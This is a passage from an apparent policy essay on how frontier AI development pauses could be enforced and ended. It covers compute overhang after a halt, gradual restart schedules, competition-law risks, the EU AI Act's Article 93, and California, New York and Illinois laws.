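If, for illustration, chips double every 12 months and efficiency doubles every 9, effective compute grows fivefold during a one-year halt. Without the halt, developers would have had the same increase, but spread over several models, and they would have learned something from each about the next. After a halt, they could use the whole increase in one training run.

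Stein-Perlman raised this objection to Pachocki's ceiling, because developers could keep improving their methods even with a limit on the models they train. He added that if China stole those methods, the slowdown would probably end suddenly. MIRI's draft would restrict research for this reason. If the restrictions made efficiency double every 27 months instead of 9, the growth over the year would be 2.7-fold, or less than 1.4-fold if the number of chips also stayed constant. But research is much harder to inspect than chips, because a few people with modest equipment can improve an algorithm.

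Governments could instead get companies to use their chips for other work. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a temporary pause on improving frontier models. A government could enforce this by requiring companies to use all their computing power for inference, meaning running existing models. IFP, a think tank, proposes using incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as developing new applications, once automated AI research passes a danger threshold. Both approaches let companies keep earning money, which should reduce the pressure to restart early.

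Reserving computing power for inference during a pause doesn't prevent a surge in training afterward, because a company can quickly switch the same chips back to training. Revenue from inference may even pay for more chips. Such a pause should therefore end gradually, for example by lowering the share of computing power reserved for inference by 10 percentage points a month.

A gradually rising limit on training runs would have a similar effect. If the limit rose slightly every day on a published schedule, developers could not start using everything they had accumulated all at once. Suppose that after the year's halt in the example, the limit, adjusted for better algorithms, starts at the old level and doubles every three months. It would take about 17 months to catch up with the available computing power, which would also keep growing. If the limit doubled only every six months, it would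 never catch up and would permanently restrict how fast training runs could grow.

A schedule alone is another way of restarting by date, with the same weakness as the expiry dates in the Iran deal. It should set the fastest permitted pace, and inspectors should keep the power to stop any run that looks too dangerous for its safeguards.

### Competition law

Companies that agree among themselves to stop developing a product risk breaking competition law, even if they mean well. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union both prohibit agreements that restrict competition, which can include agreements to limit output or technical progress.

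American courts are sceptical of safety as a defence in antitrust cases. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that the Sherman Act does not allow the defence that competition itself is unreasonable. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on technology that cleaned diesel emissions more thoroughly than the law required.

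An AI halt would differ from both cases if it prevented a serious danger to outsiders and restricted no more than necessary, but no company can be sure that a court would agree. The restart is especially risky legally because rivals deciding together when to resume would have to compare how capable their models were and how soon each could be ready, information they normally keep from one another. A joint decision to make a company wait would also look much like excluding a competitor.

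An independent auditor could reduce the antitrust risk by receiving each company's evidence separately and certifying each restart against a published standard, so that companies never vote on one another's restarts. In the United States, companies could ask the Justice Department to state in advance whether it would challenge their plan. The Defense Production Act also offers an antitrust defence for certain voluntary agreements that the government approves and supervises. A law ordering the halt would be the most secure option, because companies would be obeying the state rather than agreeing with each other.

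### What the European Commission can order

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as one behind a chatbot, to comply with its duties under the Act, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers have applied since August 2026.

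The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and then decides what to request, so it would control both the measurement and the decision. But its power to restrict or withdraw models applies to those on the European market. The act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so Article 93 looks unsuited to halting a training run like those OpenAI paused.

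Article 93 sets no time limit or review date for a restriction, and no standard for returning a model to the market. Before any restriction, the provider may offer to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make that offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The Commission could presumably end a restriction in a similar way, but the article doesn't require it to. A provider has the right to know the exact grounds for a restriction and can challenge it in the EU's courts. Judges would consider whether the Commission had acted lawfully, not whether the model had since become safe.

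Other parts of the act do include end conditions. If a serious incident occurs while a company is testing certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions, the company must reduce the danger immediately or suspend the tests until it has. When the Commission has designated a model as posing systemic risk, the provider can request a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons.

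The Commission could set the missing restart conditions case by case. Each request to restrict a model could list the problems the provider must fix, the evidence it must submit and the date by which the Commission will reply, much as the FDA does when it puts a drug trial on hold.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models comes closer to a restart rule, and it also covers development. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. If not, they must take measures such as adding safeguards or withholding the model, and then reassess the risks. The risks must be acceptable now and remain so, which gives signatories a reason to leave a margin for later models. But the signatories define what is acceptable and make the first judgement themselves.

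### State laws in America

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully and to describe the conditions under which they would do so. It would not have required them to describe the conditions for restarting.

The state's later law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, which can turn a voluntary pause clause into a legal duty. It does not give officials the power to suspend AI development. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this rule would let a developer delete a difficult restart condition on 1 March, resume training the same day, and publish the change and its justification on 31 March. Requiring publication of the justification before the change takes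 effect would close that gap.

In 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Such a ban has a built-in restart condition, because it stops applying when the risk is no longer unreasonable. Lawmakers later rewrote the act to resemble California's, and the revised version takes effect in January 2027.

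Illinois's SB 315 includes audit duties. These don't by themselves empower anyone to order a halt, but an auditor could check whether a company stopped when its framework required it to and whether it met its own conditions before resuming. OpenAI's September halt lasted 11 days at most, so an auditor who came once a year would probably arrive long after the restart. To affect the decision to restart, a statute would have to require an additional audit whenever a company pauses and keep the work stopped until the auditor had reported.
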